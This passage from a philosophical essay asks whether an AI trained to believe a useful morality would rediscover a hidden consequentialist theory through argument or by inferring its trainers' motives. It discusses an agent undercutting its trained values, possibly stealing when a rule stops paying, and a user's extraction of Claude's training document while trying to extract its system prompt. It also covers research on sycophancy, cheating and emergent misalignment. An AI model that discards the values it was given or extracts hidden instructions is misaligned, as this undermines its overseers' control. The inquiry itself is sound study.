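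Scholars disagree about how much weight Sidgwick put on utilitarianism's fit with common sense. According to Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, Rawls read Sidgwick's whole case for utilitarianism as an argument that it explains common-sense morality and coheres with it better than its competitors do, while Peter Singer thought Sidgwick derived utilitarianism from self-evident principles. If Singer is right, the pattern in the rules can make a believer in ordinary morality receptive to utilitarianism, but the argument for it has to come from those principles.

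### From axioms

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that such an agent might find more impressive than any pattern in the rules. Utilitarians add up the good of different people. Mill and Sidgwick had taken this step for granted, according to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025), but Harsanyi derived it from premises that do not mention utilitarianism.

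Utility here is a number that represents how someone ranks gambles. If a woman likes bananas best and coconuts least, we can give them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.5. Such numbers exist for anyone whose ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms, independence, states that if someone prefers one prospect to another, they still prefer it after the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both.

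The theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's ranking of prospects obeys the axioms.
- The overall moral ranking obeys them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the last condition the *ex ante* Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how a gamble will turn out. Given these conditions, one can choose scales for the individual utilities so that the moral value of a prospect p is

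V(p) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) uᵢ(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in that outcome. One prospect is then better than another exactly when the individuals' expected utilities add up to more.

The conditions rule out a lot, even though they look mild. Suppose a moral observer cares especially about people who have little, and therefore maximises the expected sum of the square roots of people's utilities. The observer must choose between a coin toss that decides which of two people gets a utility of 16 and which gets nothing, and a sure outcome that gives each person 7.

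| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utility for each person | Expected sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | (16, 0) | (0, 16) | 8 | 4 |
| Sure outcome | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 7 | 5.29 |

The observer prefers the sure outcome, because twice the square root of 7 is about 5.29. But both people prefer the lottery. The observer's concern for people with little has therefore led to a choice that violates the Pareto principle.

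The proof rules out every other formula. Let V(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome in which the two people have utilities a and b, with V(0, 0) = 0. Suppose a coin toss gives both people 16 on heads and both nothing on tails. Each person has an even chance of 16 in this lottery and in the one in the table, so the two lotteries are equally good for each person and must be equally good overall. Therefore V(16, 16) = V(16, 0) + V(0, 16). The value of benefiting both people is the sum of the values of benefiting each, so the gap between them has no separate weight. An observer who ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person violates this equation, because they give the coin toss an expected value of 8 and the lottery in the table a value of 0.

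The observer who uses square roots passes this test but fails another. If the second person stays at 0 and the first is offered either 8 for certain or an even chance of 16 or nothing, the first is indifferent, because that is what her utilities mean. Nobody else has anything at stake, so V(8, 0) must be half of V(16, 0). But the square root of 8 is about 2.83, and half the square root of 16 is 2. Only a formula in which moral value rises in proportion to each person's utility passes both tests. The proof assumes that any combination of outcomes for the two people is possible. It does not settle how much each person counts, so equal weights require a further principle of impartiality.

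Harsanyi had another argument, which an agent brought up to put itself in other people's places might find more natural. He asked what a rational person would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Such a person would choose the outcome (16, 0) over (7, 7), because its expected value is 8 rather than 7. Rawls posed a similar question but argued that people in that position should make the worst outcome as good as possible, which favors (7, 7).

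The economist Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection to Harsanyi's conditions in 1967. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, and getting it would be equally good for either of them. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as giving the kidney to the first patient, because the utilities add up to the same total in both cases. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives the second patient a fair chance. If they are right, the moral ranking does not obey the axioms of expected utility.

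Defenders of the axioms reply that the outcomes need a fuller description. They say that getting a kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism, and may be a better one. This reply restores consistency, but it makes fairness part of what makes outcomes good, so a believer in M who accepts it has kept part of M in the new theory. And if people may redescribe outcomes whenever the axioms give an unwelcome answer, the axioms no longer constrain very much.

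An egalitarian might instead reject the Pareto principle for gambles. Everybody knows before the coin in the table lands that one of the two people will end up with nothing. If an observer would regret that result whichever way the coin fell, it is odd to insist that the observer must welcome the toss. Given the theorem, a believer in M must therefore give up either a view about fairness or equality or one of the premises, and logic alone does not determine which.

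An agent that accepts every premise of the theorem has still not arrived at utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem record how people rank gambles and may not measure how well off they are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a case where a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total is the same as if one had 10 and the other none, but their utilities add up to about 4.47 in the equal case and 3.16 in the unequal one. The theorem then ranks the equal outcome higher and so supports prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

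To get from there to utilitarianism, one has to add that a gamble is as good for someone as its expected well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this looks implausible at first, since it would make a double-or-nothing bet on one's whole well-being as good as keeping what one has. Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, talk of well-being had no settled scale, much as one box can be "twice the size" of another in height or in volume. If so, Harsanyi was proposing one way to make an unclear quantity precise, not confusing utility with well-being.

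For a believer in M, the widest gap concerns acts. Greaves distinguishes three parts of textbook utilitarianism: an account of well-being, the rule for adding it up, and the claim that people ought to maximise the good. Harsanyi's theorem bears only on the second. A believer in M can agree about which outcomes are better and still hold that she may not steal to bring about the best one. An agent that already suspected that only outcomes matter could use the theorem to work out which version of consequentialism to adopt, but one that believes in rights would learn from it only how to rank prospects where no rights are at stake.

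### From texts and debate

An agent with access to a library can read Sidgwick, Harsanyi and their critics in an afternoon and argue about them with other agents, so it doesn't need to rediscover any of this for itself. How this would affect its belief in M depends partly on how easily reading and argument change its mind.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much argument and reading change the opinions that models express. To test argument, they took 39 moral principles from *Justice*, a popular book by the political philosopher Michael Sandel, and had models write 600 dilemmas based on them. In one, a group of street artists has a permit to assemble but not to use loudspeakers, and officials must decide whether to allow the performance. The researchers kept 60 dilemmas on which different models disagreed, 30 for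 commercial models and 30 for open ones. They added requests that one model would answer and another would refuse for safety reasons. Two models then discussed each question for up to ten rounds and gave their answers again.

The reading tests used political questions instead. The models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive. Before and after reading, they answered 51 questions on topics such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics.

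| Model | Answers changed after debate | Answers changed after reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% |

GPT-5 changed its answer 72.7 percent of the time when the other model was told to persuade it with facts and data. Geng and colleagues also asked the models what they would do in each situation, and had another model judge which side the reply favoured. On this measure, Claude 4 Sonnet changed sides in 40 percent of debates, far more often than it changed its stated opinion. Stated opinions changed early in a conversation, while choices of action kept changing as it grew longer.

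These figures show that argument can change the moral opinions of 2025 models, but not that the models were discovering anything. The researchers chose questions on which two models started on opposite sides, so if both changed their minds, they swapped positions, and at most one could have moved towards the truth. Reading also tended to move models towards the politics of the text, whether conservative or progressive.

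Some evidence also suggests that the models were not responding to the arguments relevant to each question. Geng and colleagues found that blanking out as many as 200 of the sentences most closely related to a topic had no consistent effect on how far opinions shifted, and that giving a model only those sentences did not reproduce the shift. They conclude that the general framing of a long text matters more than any particular information in it. If a believer in M changed her mind in this way after reading Sidgwick, she might change it back after reading Kant.

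The same models changed their opinions less when they did their own research on the web, with GPT-5 changing only 1.7 percent of its stated political opinions. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents tend to collect short extracts and summaries. An agent that looked up a summary of *Reasons and Persons* might therefore be more likely to keep believing M than one that read the book.

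These results are only indirect evidence about whether C can stay hidden. The debate figures combine moral dilemmas with safety requests, and nobody in the reading tests studied moral philosophy. Each dilemma required a decision about a case, whereas C is a claim about what makes any decision right. The researchers also measured opinions right after each activity, so the changes may not have lasted. Facts that other researchers implanted by training held up much better in debate, but that training used tens of thousands of documents, and the dilemmas were questions on which models already disagreed. M might be as stable as the implanted facts or as changeable as the opinions on the dilemmas, depending on how thoroughly its designers installed it.

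### Why a well-read agent might reject C

Sidgwick's pattern supports C only if no other theory explains it equally well, and several theories explain much of it. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that we have several basic duties, including to keep promises, to avoid harming people and to do good. Each duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Anna may keep the van because her duty to her sick daughter outweighs her duty to Ben. Sidgwick had treated the need for exceptions as a sign that common-sense rules could not be fundamental. In Ross's theory they can be, because an exception is a case in which another duty is stronger.

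Ross also offered a case in which his theory and C conflict. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. C implies that the promise should be broken, which Ross thought plainly wrong. But his own theory is weak here too, because it has no formula for how much a promise weighs. Sidgwick could argue that utility supplies the common measure Ross lacks, and Ross could reply that a simple measure is no advantage if it gives the wrong answers.

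A Kantian can explain Anna's case by saying that Ben's lie cancels the promise because it used her without her real agreement. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Anna could reasonably reject a principle that bound her to promises made under threat, and Ben could hardly complain if she did. Parfit later argued, in *On What Matters* (2011), that the best forms of Kantian ethics and contractualism lead to the same principles as rule consequentialism. If he was right, an agent might follow any of these arguments a long way without arriving at C.

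M and C differ most over cases in which breaking one of M's rules would do more good. An agent that trusts its judgement that such acts are wrong will count these cases as evidence against C. Believing M can therefore make an agent somewhat less likely to accept C, because the agent would test C against convictions that belong to M. This effect is weaker for an agent that gives little weight to intuitions about cases, or that suspects them because it cares more about having a single principle.

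Reading the literature does not force anyone to believe C, since expert philosophers know these arguments and still disagree. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers) collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. On normative ethics, somewhat more than a third accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and a little under a third each favoured deontology and consequentialism. Consequentialism here includes views other than C, so the share who accept C must be smaller.

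This disagreement is less reassuring for someone who wants to hide C than it first appears. Human philosophers have limited time and may defend the views they became known for early in their careers, and a more capable reasoner might settle questions they have not. More importantly, an agent rediscovers C if it gives C serious credence, even without becoming certain of it. A reasoner that treats expert opinion as evidence, and finds that a sizeable minority of experts favour consequentialism, has good reason not to dismiss C. It will find it hard to stay completely confident in M, even though the wide disagreement lets it avoid converting fully to C.

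### Whether there is a moral truth to find

If C is true and good reasoning tends to lead people to moral truths, then M is less secure the better an agent reasons. M's designers could remove particular books and arguments, but the agent would keep finding new ones, because more than one argument would lead to C. On this assumption, philosophers still disagree only because they have not yet reasoned well enough. But their disagreement could equally be a sign that C is false, or that moral reasoning does not track the truth very well.

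If C is false and some other theory is true, the same agent would tend to reject C on its merits, so nobody would need to hide C. But the agent might also give up M. People chose M for its effects, and the most useful morality to believe is very unlikely to be the true one. An agent that found the truth might therefore replace M with a theory that neither it nor M's designers had expected.

If there is no moral truth, the view an agent reaches through careful reasoning depends on the convictions it starts with and on how it revises them when they conflict. An agent that begins with M and wants to preserve as many of its judgements as possible could reflect for a very long time and still believe something close to M. One that strongly prefers simple principles might move from M to C even though C is no truer than M. What an agent happens to read could also matter, as it did for the models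 that Geng and colleagues tested.

Philosophers disagree about which of these situations we are in. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 69 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards cognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false, and about 21 percent favoured non-cognitivism. A cognitivist can still hold that all such beliefs are false.

Some people would welcome an AI that revises its morality in these ways. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that humanity should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them. The blogger points out that nearly every past society did things that later people found monstrous, thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception, and argues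 that locking in present values would preserve whatever mistakes they contain. Before any handover, the AIs would have to show that they are aligned, consistent over time, good at philosophy and still willing to change their values.

Under the proposal, AIs should find the moral facts and act on them, if there are any. If there are none, they should look for a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament that gives half its seats to people who want the greatest total welfare, 30 percent to people who hold a person-affecting view, and 20 percent to people who think an extra life makes the world better only above a certain level of welfare. These are all views about which populations are better, so an AI that consulted such a parliament would already be thinking a good deal about outcomes.

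Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that reflection might push an AI towards a tidy moral system that nobody wants. He replies that if rationality requires coherent moral beliefs, people should welcome the push, and if it does not, a philosophically able AI will see no special importance in coherence and will not be drawn towards it. The second claim is doubtful, because training might reward an AI for consistency in mathematics and programming, and the AI might carry the habit into ethics whether or not ethics requires it. It could then replace M with C because C is neater.

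Willingness to change one's mind is also, on its own, a poor test of good moral reasoning, because a model that gives up its opinion in half its debates passes easily. A better test would check whether the model resists bad arguments for conclusions it already favours and yields to good arguments against them. This test requires some agreement about which moral arguments are good. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers who disagree about normative ethics could still judge the quality of an argument, but their disagreement would make it harder to check whether the AIs had reached the right conclusions.

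A developer who followed this advice would have to give up on installing M permanently, since the AI would be supposed to look for what its makers got wrong. Giving up on this could be a mistake if C is true and believing it does harm. But C may be self-effacing for people and not for AIs. Many of the reasons people would do worse if they believed C, such as their tendency to make exceptions in their own favour, might not apply to a well-designed AI.

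Bentham's Bulldog approvingly quotes Anthropic's hope that, if there is a true and universal ethics, its model Claude will "be a good agent according to this true ethics". If C is the true ethics and is self-effacing for Claude, the best agent by C's standard would believe M. Claude could then fulfill Anthropic's hope without ever discovering C.

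## Rediscovery through knowledge of one's own training

An agent that has never read Sidgwick might still come to suspect C by asking where its morality came from. It could reason like this:

1. I believe M, which includes the claim that theft is wrong in itself.
2. My trainers caused me to believe M.
3. They did this because they expected good results from my believing it, and not because they thought it was true.
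4. People who choose a moral belief for its results probably think that results are what matter, so my trainers probably believe C.
5. If my trainers are good judges of moral questions, C is more likely to be true than I thought.

The agent can describe its own opinions, and it can easily find out that people train AI systems to have opinions. Working out why its trainers chose M is much harder, and the agent cannot do it from M alone, because many motives would lead to the same training. A company might train a model to condemn theft because its staff think theft is wrong, because customers would complain otherwise, or because its staff disagree about moral theory and could all accept M.

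The agent might learn more from gaps in what it knows. If it can discuss Aristotle and Kant in detail but has never heard of Sidgwick, coming across a reference to him gives it reason to wonder who removed him from its training data and why. People who simply believed M would have had little reason to remove him, and people who hide a theory usually expect that others would find it convincing.

If the agent works out that its trainers chose M for its effects, it loses a reason to believe M, because it can no longer treat its training as testimony from people who believed M. Philosophers call this undercutting. The agent may also gain a reason to believe C, because its trainers believed C. Either can happen without the other. If a man's thermometer reads 20 degrees and he learns that somebody painted the needle on, he loses his reason to believe the reading but gains no reason to think the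 room is warmer or colder. If he also learns that the painter had just looked at a working thermometer and taken off her coat, he has some evidence that the room is warm.

### Beliefs with the wrong kind of cause

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses its support because its origin had nothing to do with its truth. Explaining what caused a belief does not always undermine it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. By contrast, "You just believe that because your parents did" names a cause that does not seem to be a reason.

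In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, truths of meaning and truths about the world), while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he accepted the distinction partly because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

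White argues that any force such discoveries have comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because equally able philosophers disagree with him, and how he formed his opinion gives him no further reason to. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that the worry is about reliability and would remain if nobody disagreed. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, people who found out would have reason to doubt it. This matters for M because Parfit's hypnotists would leave nobody who disagreed with it.

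The best-known debunking argument in ethics concerns evolution. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) directs it at moral realists, who think some evaluative truths hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. A creature that saw danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People in very different cultures value their own survival, favour their children and think they should repay help. Realists have to explain how natural selection's influence on these values relates to moral truth.

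If realists say that selection's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, then people's values are probably mostly wrong. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer, since the boat could arrive only by luck. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Returning favours helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, as did pulling a hand away from a hot surface, and this explains the tendency whether or not anyone has a reason to return favours. Street takes the problems with both answers as a reason to reject realism. If moral truths depend on our own attitudes, nobody has to explain why our values match truths that are independent of them.

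Realists have answers to the dilemma. Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that realists have a tenable position whether a certain normative claim is true or false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already face.

Street has to speculate about our ancestors to explain our values, but an agent that knows why its trainers chose M knows that they selected it for what it would make the agent do. Learning about evolution can only take support away from a moral belief, but learning about the trainers could also give the agent evidence for C, because trainers, unlike natural selection, have opinions about ethics.

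Trainers who believe C also select for good outcomes, whereas evolution selects for offspring. If C is true, an agent that follows M will usually do what is right, although M's explanation of why those acts are right will be false. The discovery would then undermine the agent's belief that theft is wrong in itself much more than its belief that it should not steal.

Debunking can also undermine belief in C. The trainers may have learned C from their teachers, and Street's argument applies to the values behind it, such as the thought that suffering is bad. An agent that doubts M because of M's origin should also examine the origin of C, and may end up less sure of both.

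### Whether a trained agent has independent reasons

The main reply to debunking arguments is that people can find new support for a belief that had a bad origin. Vavova mentions someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, and who should doubt this belief but can check it in an atlas. An agent that doubts M would also need an independent way to check it.

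Vavova argues that you can't dismiss evidence that a belief was manipulated by relying on that same belief. In Vavova's example, you take part in an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you that the therapy works, so you buy your grandmother a dog. The experimenters later write to tell you that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data convincing. You can't reply that pet therapy does work, that you believe it does, and that you were therefore in the other half, because the letter gave you reason to doubt your judgment that it works.

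Ronald Dworkin accepted replies of this kind, and thought that people with good reasons for a belief could count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova finds this absurd, because it would let people ignore even the most damning evidence that they had made a mistake. She proposes that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means independent of the belief in question and of the arguments and evidence for it. "Mistaken" includes being unreliable or irrational as well as wrong.

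A stricter rule would require people to revise a belief whenever they *lack* independent reason to think they are right. Vavova rejects this rule because it leads to scepticism about nearly everything. Nobody has independent reason to think they are not a brain in a vat, because that possibility calls all their evidence into question.

The choice between these rules matters for a trained agent. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has no beliefs left from which to judge whether he was likely to go wrong. The strict rule still requires him to revise. Vavova's rule does not, because he has no independent reason to think he is mistaken. Applied to M, Vavova's rule oddly implies that an agent whose trainers gave it one false moral belief would have to doubt that belief, but an agent whose trainers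 shaped all its beliefs could keep them.

No realistic agent is quite in that position. A realistic agent's knowledge of mathematics, of how training works and of what its trainers wrote to each other does not rest on M. From this knowledge alone, it can establish that its trainers did not choose M for its truth. It may not be able to establish whether beliefs chosen for their good effects tend to be true, because that would require moral knowledge that its training did not supply. Street makes a similar point about reflection in general. People can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, so if all of them have the same bad origin, the judgements used for testing are as suspect as the ones being tested.

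How much independent support an agent has for M therefore depends on how much of its moral outlook came from the people who chose M. A language model learns a great deal about morality in pretraining from millions of writers who weren't trying to shape it, and it could compare M with their views. For example, Ross published his defence of promise-keeping in 1930, so no AI developer influenced it. The comparison would support most of M, but not its most demanding parts.

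This check is useful but far from perfect, because the trainers may have chosen which writers the agent read, and the agent's training may affect which arguments it finds convincing. Street's argument can also be made against the writers' own values. The agent should probably become less confident in M but not abandon it, and it should lose more confidence if its trainers controlled its reading as well as its finetuning.

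Philosophers disagree about how strongly a suspect origin, by itself, counts against a belief. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that learning where a belief came from can weaken its justification without any further evidence. His example is a theist who learns that her theism is due to her religious upbringing. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which such a discovery gives a person reason to act on the worry but not to give up the belief. Even this milder response could be bad for someone hiding C, because an agent that acted on its worry about M might well start by reading more moral philosophy.

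The agent might instead find its trainers' reason for choosing M reassuring, since it is surely good to have beliefs that do good. But a belief's good effects are not evidence that it is true, and Williams thought that this kind of reassurance could even weaken a moral belief. Smyth's explanation, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, is that someone whose only reason for avoiding violence is that this disposition generally does good cannot say why they should refrain when an act of violence would clearly do more good.

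Smyth borrows a political example from Edward Craig. People enthrone a king to protect them from early and violent death. Then a rebellion breaks out, and the king orders them into battle. If they are loyal only because he keeps them safe, they will walk away, and he will be unable to keep anyone safe. The king can protect them only if their loyalty does not depend on his protection. In the same way, an agent that does not steal only because its trainers found this rule useful might steal when the rule stops being useful.

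### A numerical example

Some invented numbers can illustrate how far the discovery might move an agent towards C. Suppose its credence in C is 0.2, going by the arguments alone. It thinks that its trainers would believe C with probability 0.6 if C is true and 0.3 if C is false, because people who think hard about ethics are somewhat sensitive to the truth. Trainers who believe C would install M for its effects half the time, and nobody else would do so. The probability that its trainers believe C and install M for its effects is then

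0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if C is true, and

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 if C is false.

The discovery is twice as likely if C is true, so it doubles the odds on C from 1:4 to 1:2:

P(C | discovery) = (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 1/3.

Suppose instead that the agent thinks its trainers would be equally likely to believe C whether or not it is true. The discovery is then no evidence for or against C, and the agent's credence in C stays at 0.2. M still loses the support it had from the agent's education.

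That lost support may have been lowering the agent's confidence in C. Before the discovery, the agent may have assumed that its trainers taught it M because they believed M, and thought that they were twice as likely to do this if C is false. This assumption would have halved the odds on C from 1:4 to 1:8. Dropping the assumption returns the odds to 1:4, even though the agent has gained no evidence for C.

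| What the agent thinks of its trainers | Odds on C | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|
| They taught M because they believed it | 1:8 | 0.11 |
| They taught M for its effects, but are no guide to moral truth | 1:4 | 0.20 |
| They taught M for its effects because they believed C, and are some guide to moral truth | 1:2 | 0.33 |

An agent could therefore triple its credence in C, from 0.11 to about one third, which is high enough to count as rediscovery. Undercutting accounts for the rise to 0.20, and the trainers' opinion accounts for the rest.

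The example favors C by assuming that only believers in C would install M for its effects. A company might do so just to please its customers. Suppose that trainers who do not believe C would install M for its effects a quarter of the time. The probability of the discovery is then 0.40 if C is true and 0.325 if C is false, so the agent's credence in C rises only from 0.20 to about 0.24. If they would do it half the time, the same rate as believers in C, the discovery is no evidence for C. It therefore matters most whether the agent can find out what its trainers believed, as well as what they did.

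The trainers' opinion is also weaker evidence if the agent already knows what they know. If they believe C because they read Sidgwick and Harsanyi, and the agent has weighed the same arguments, their belief gives it little further evidence for C. Fifty colleagues who persuaded each other also provide less evidence than fifty people who reached the same view independently.

### What language models can tell about their training

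Researchers can train a language model to have a trait and then ask it about that trait, so there is evidence on how much such an agent can learn about its own training.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which a model identified an unnamed city as Paris, gives some evidence of how reliable such inferences are. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short documents about each of five unnamed cities. The known cities in these documents were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single document revealed the answer. The model essentially failed when given up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of being trained on them, so it had probably worked out the cities during training rather than when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where they were compared, but performance was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions in another task.

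In January 2025 Betley and colleagues published *Tell me about yourself*, which asked whether models can also describe behaviour that is not described in their training data. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they finetuned models to make risky choices. When asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, one model answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on examples of insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

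An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also describes, makes it less likely that a model gives such answers by guessing what AI systems are usually like. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes of the options. The models could then report their weights accurately without observing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge about AI.

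If an agent can report the weights behind its moral decisions in the same way, it might find that those weights do not fit M. For example, it could notice that it gives little weight to whether an act is theft and a lot to who gets hurt, and wonder why it had described its morality differently.

Earlier research found that finetuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it toxic in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, finetuned GPT-4.1 models on data that caused this effect and then on data that reversed it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did, without seeing any examples of their own behaviour. But a misaligned model might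 describe all AI systems as harmful, in which case its self-rating would be weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this problem and got much less encouraging results. They measured the behaviour of 12 models on nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy test, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back, then asked the model to predict these rates. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give way in any subject.

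To test whether the predictions were about the model itself, the researchers asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared its predictions with those of other models. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions matched the pattern of behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not match it at all.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
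|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
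| The measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself were almost as accurate for other models as for itself. Asking about "you" mainly led models to describe harmful behaviour as less common. The three larger models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, although a small improvement is possible given the uncertainty.

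Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before finetuning. This ability did not generalise broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

These results can be consistent with those of Betley and Plunkett, who asked about a single trait that training had just strengthened. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something in many different situations, and they suggest that a model may not internally represent such a rate, even though its behaviour produces one. An agent might therefore be able to report that it thinks theft is wrong in itself and still be bad at predicting when it would steal.

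Poor self-knowledge would do little to protect M, however. Blandfort and Pawar think that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from texts about them. Such texts also explain that developers train assistants to have certain values, so an agent that knew nothing specific about itself could still conclude that somebody had chosen its morality.

### A recovered training document

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude 4.5 Opus to reproduce much of a document that Anthropic had used to train the model's character. Willison (2025) quotes his account in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. On the day the model came out, Weiss was trying to extract its system message, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. He was used to Claude models inventing parts of this message, but this time the output included a section called "soul_overview" that sounded unusually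 specific. He generated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical. The text he eventually recovered was about 14,000 tokens long.

Weiss concluded that the text was too stable for the model to be inventing it, but had too many small losses to be read from the model's instructions, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025). Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, then confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic "did train Claude on it". She also said that the extracted versions were not always accurate but mostly faithful, as Particle.news reported in *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full document, now over 35,000 tokens long, as Willison (2026) describes in *Claude's new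 constitution*.

The incident shows that a model can retain long passages of the text that shaped its values, and that an outsider can extract them. If the training data included a memo about why the trainers chose M, the agent might later recall it. The trainers could avoid this by using only texts that treat M as true, as in synthetic document finetuning. Even then, an agent that recalled thousands of similar articles defending M might wonder who had written them.

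But Claude was recalling a text, and Weiss, not Claude, worked out what it was. The document also wasn't a cover story for another theory that Anthropic wanted to hide from the model. The finetuning experiments are limited in a similar way. A model's report that it writes insecure code describes a trait but doesn't explain why anyone would want a model to have it. The researchers gave it the trait to find out whether it would notice, and nothing in its answer suggests that it had guessed this.

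An agent would have to combine what it knows about itself with what it knows about its trainers to guess their motive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tests a simple version of this ability and cites research in which models absorbed more from sources that their training had shown to be reliable. Researchers could test the ability more directly by training a model on documents about two imaginary companies, one that teaches its models what it believes and one that teaches them whatever has good effects. They could then install M and ask the model which company had probably made it, and how sure it was that M was true.

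Outside the laboratory, an agent that can search the web may not need to guess, because it can read what its developers have published. People who believe in esoteric moralities do write about them. Smyth points to a book in which Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's view that some moral truths should stay secret. They admit that "arguably, we should not even have written this chapter", but say that leaving it out would have suggested that Sidgwick's position, and therefore utilitarianism, was indefensible. Smyth objects that people who hold an esoteric theory should want most readers to think it indefensible, and suspects that de Lazari-Radek and Singer wrote the chapter because they love philosophy.

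## What the theory tells an agent that has found it

An agent that has rediscovered C may still have reason to stop believing it. Whoever gave this agent M thought that believing C would make things go worse, but they may have had human beings or a less able agent in mind. Philosophers have given several reasons to expect belief in C to do harm, and most of them concern human weaknesses.

### Which grounds survive greater ability

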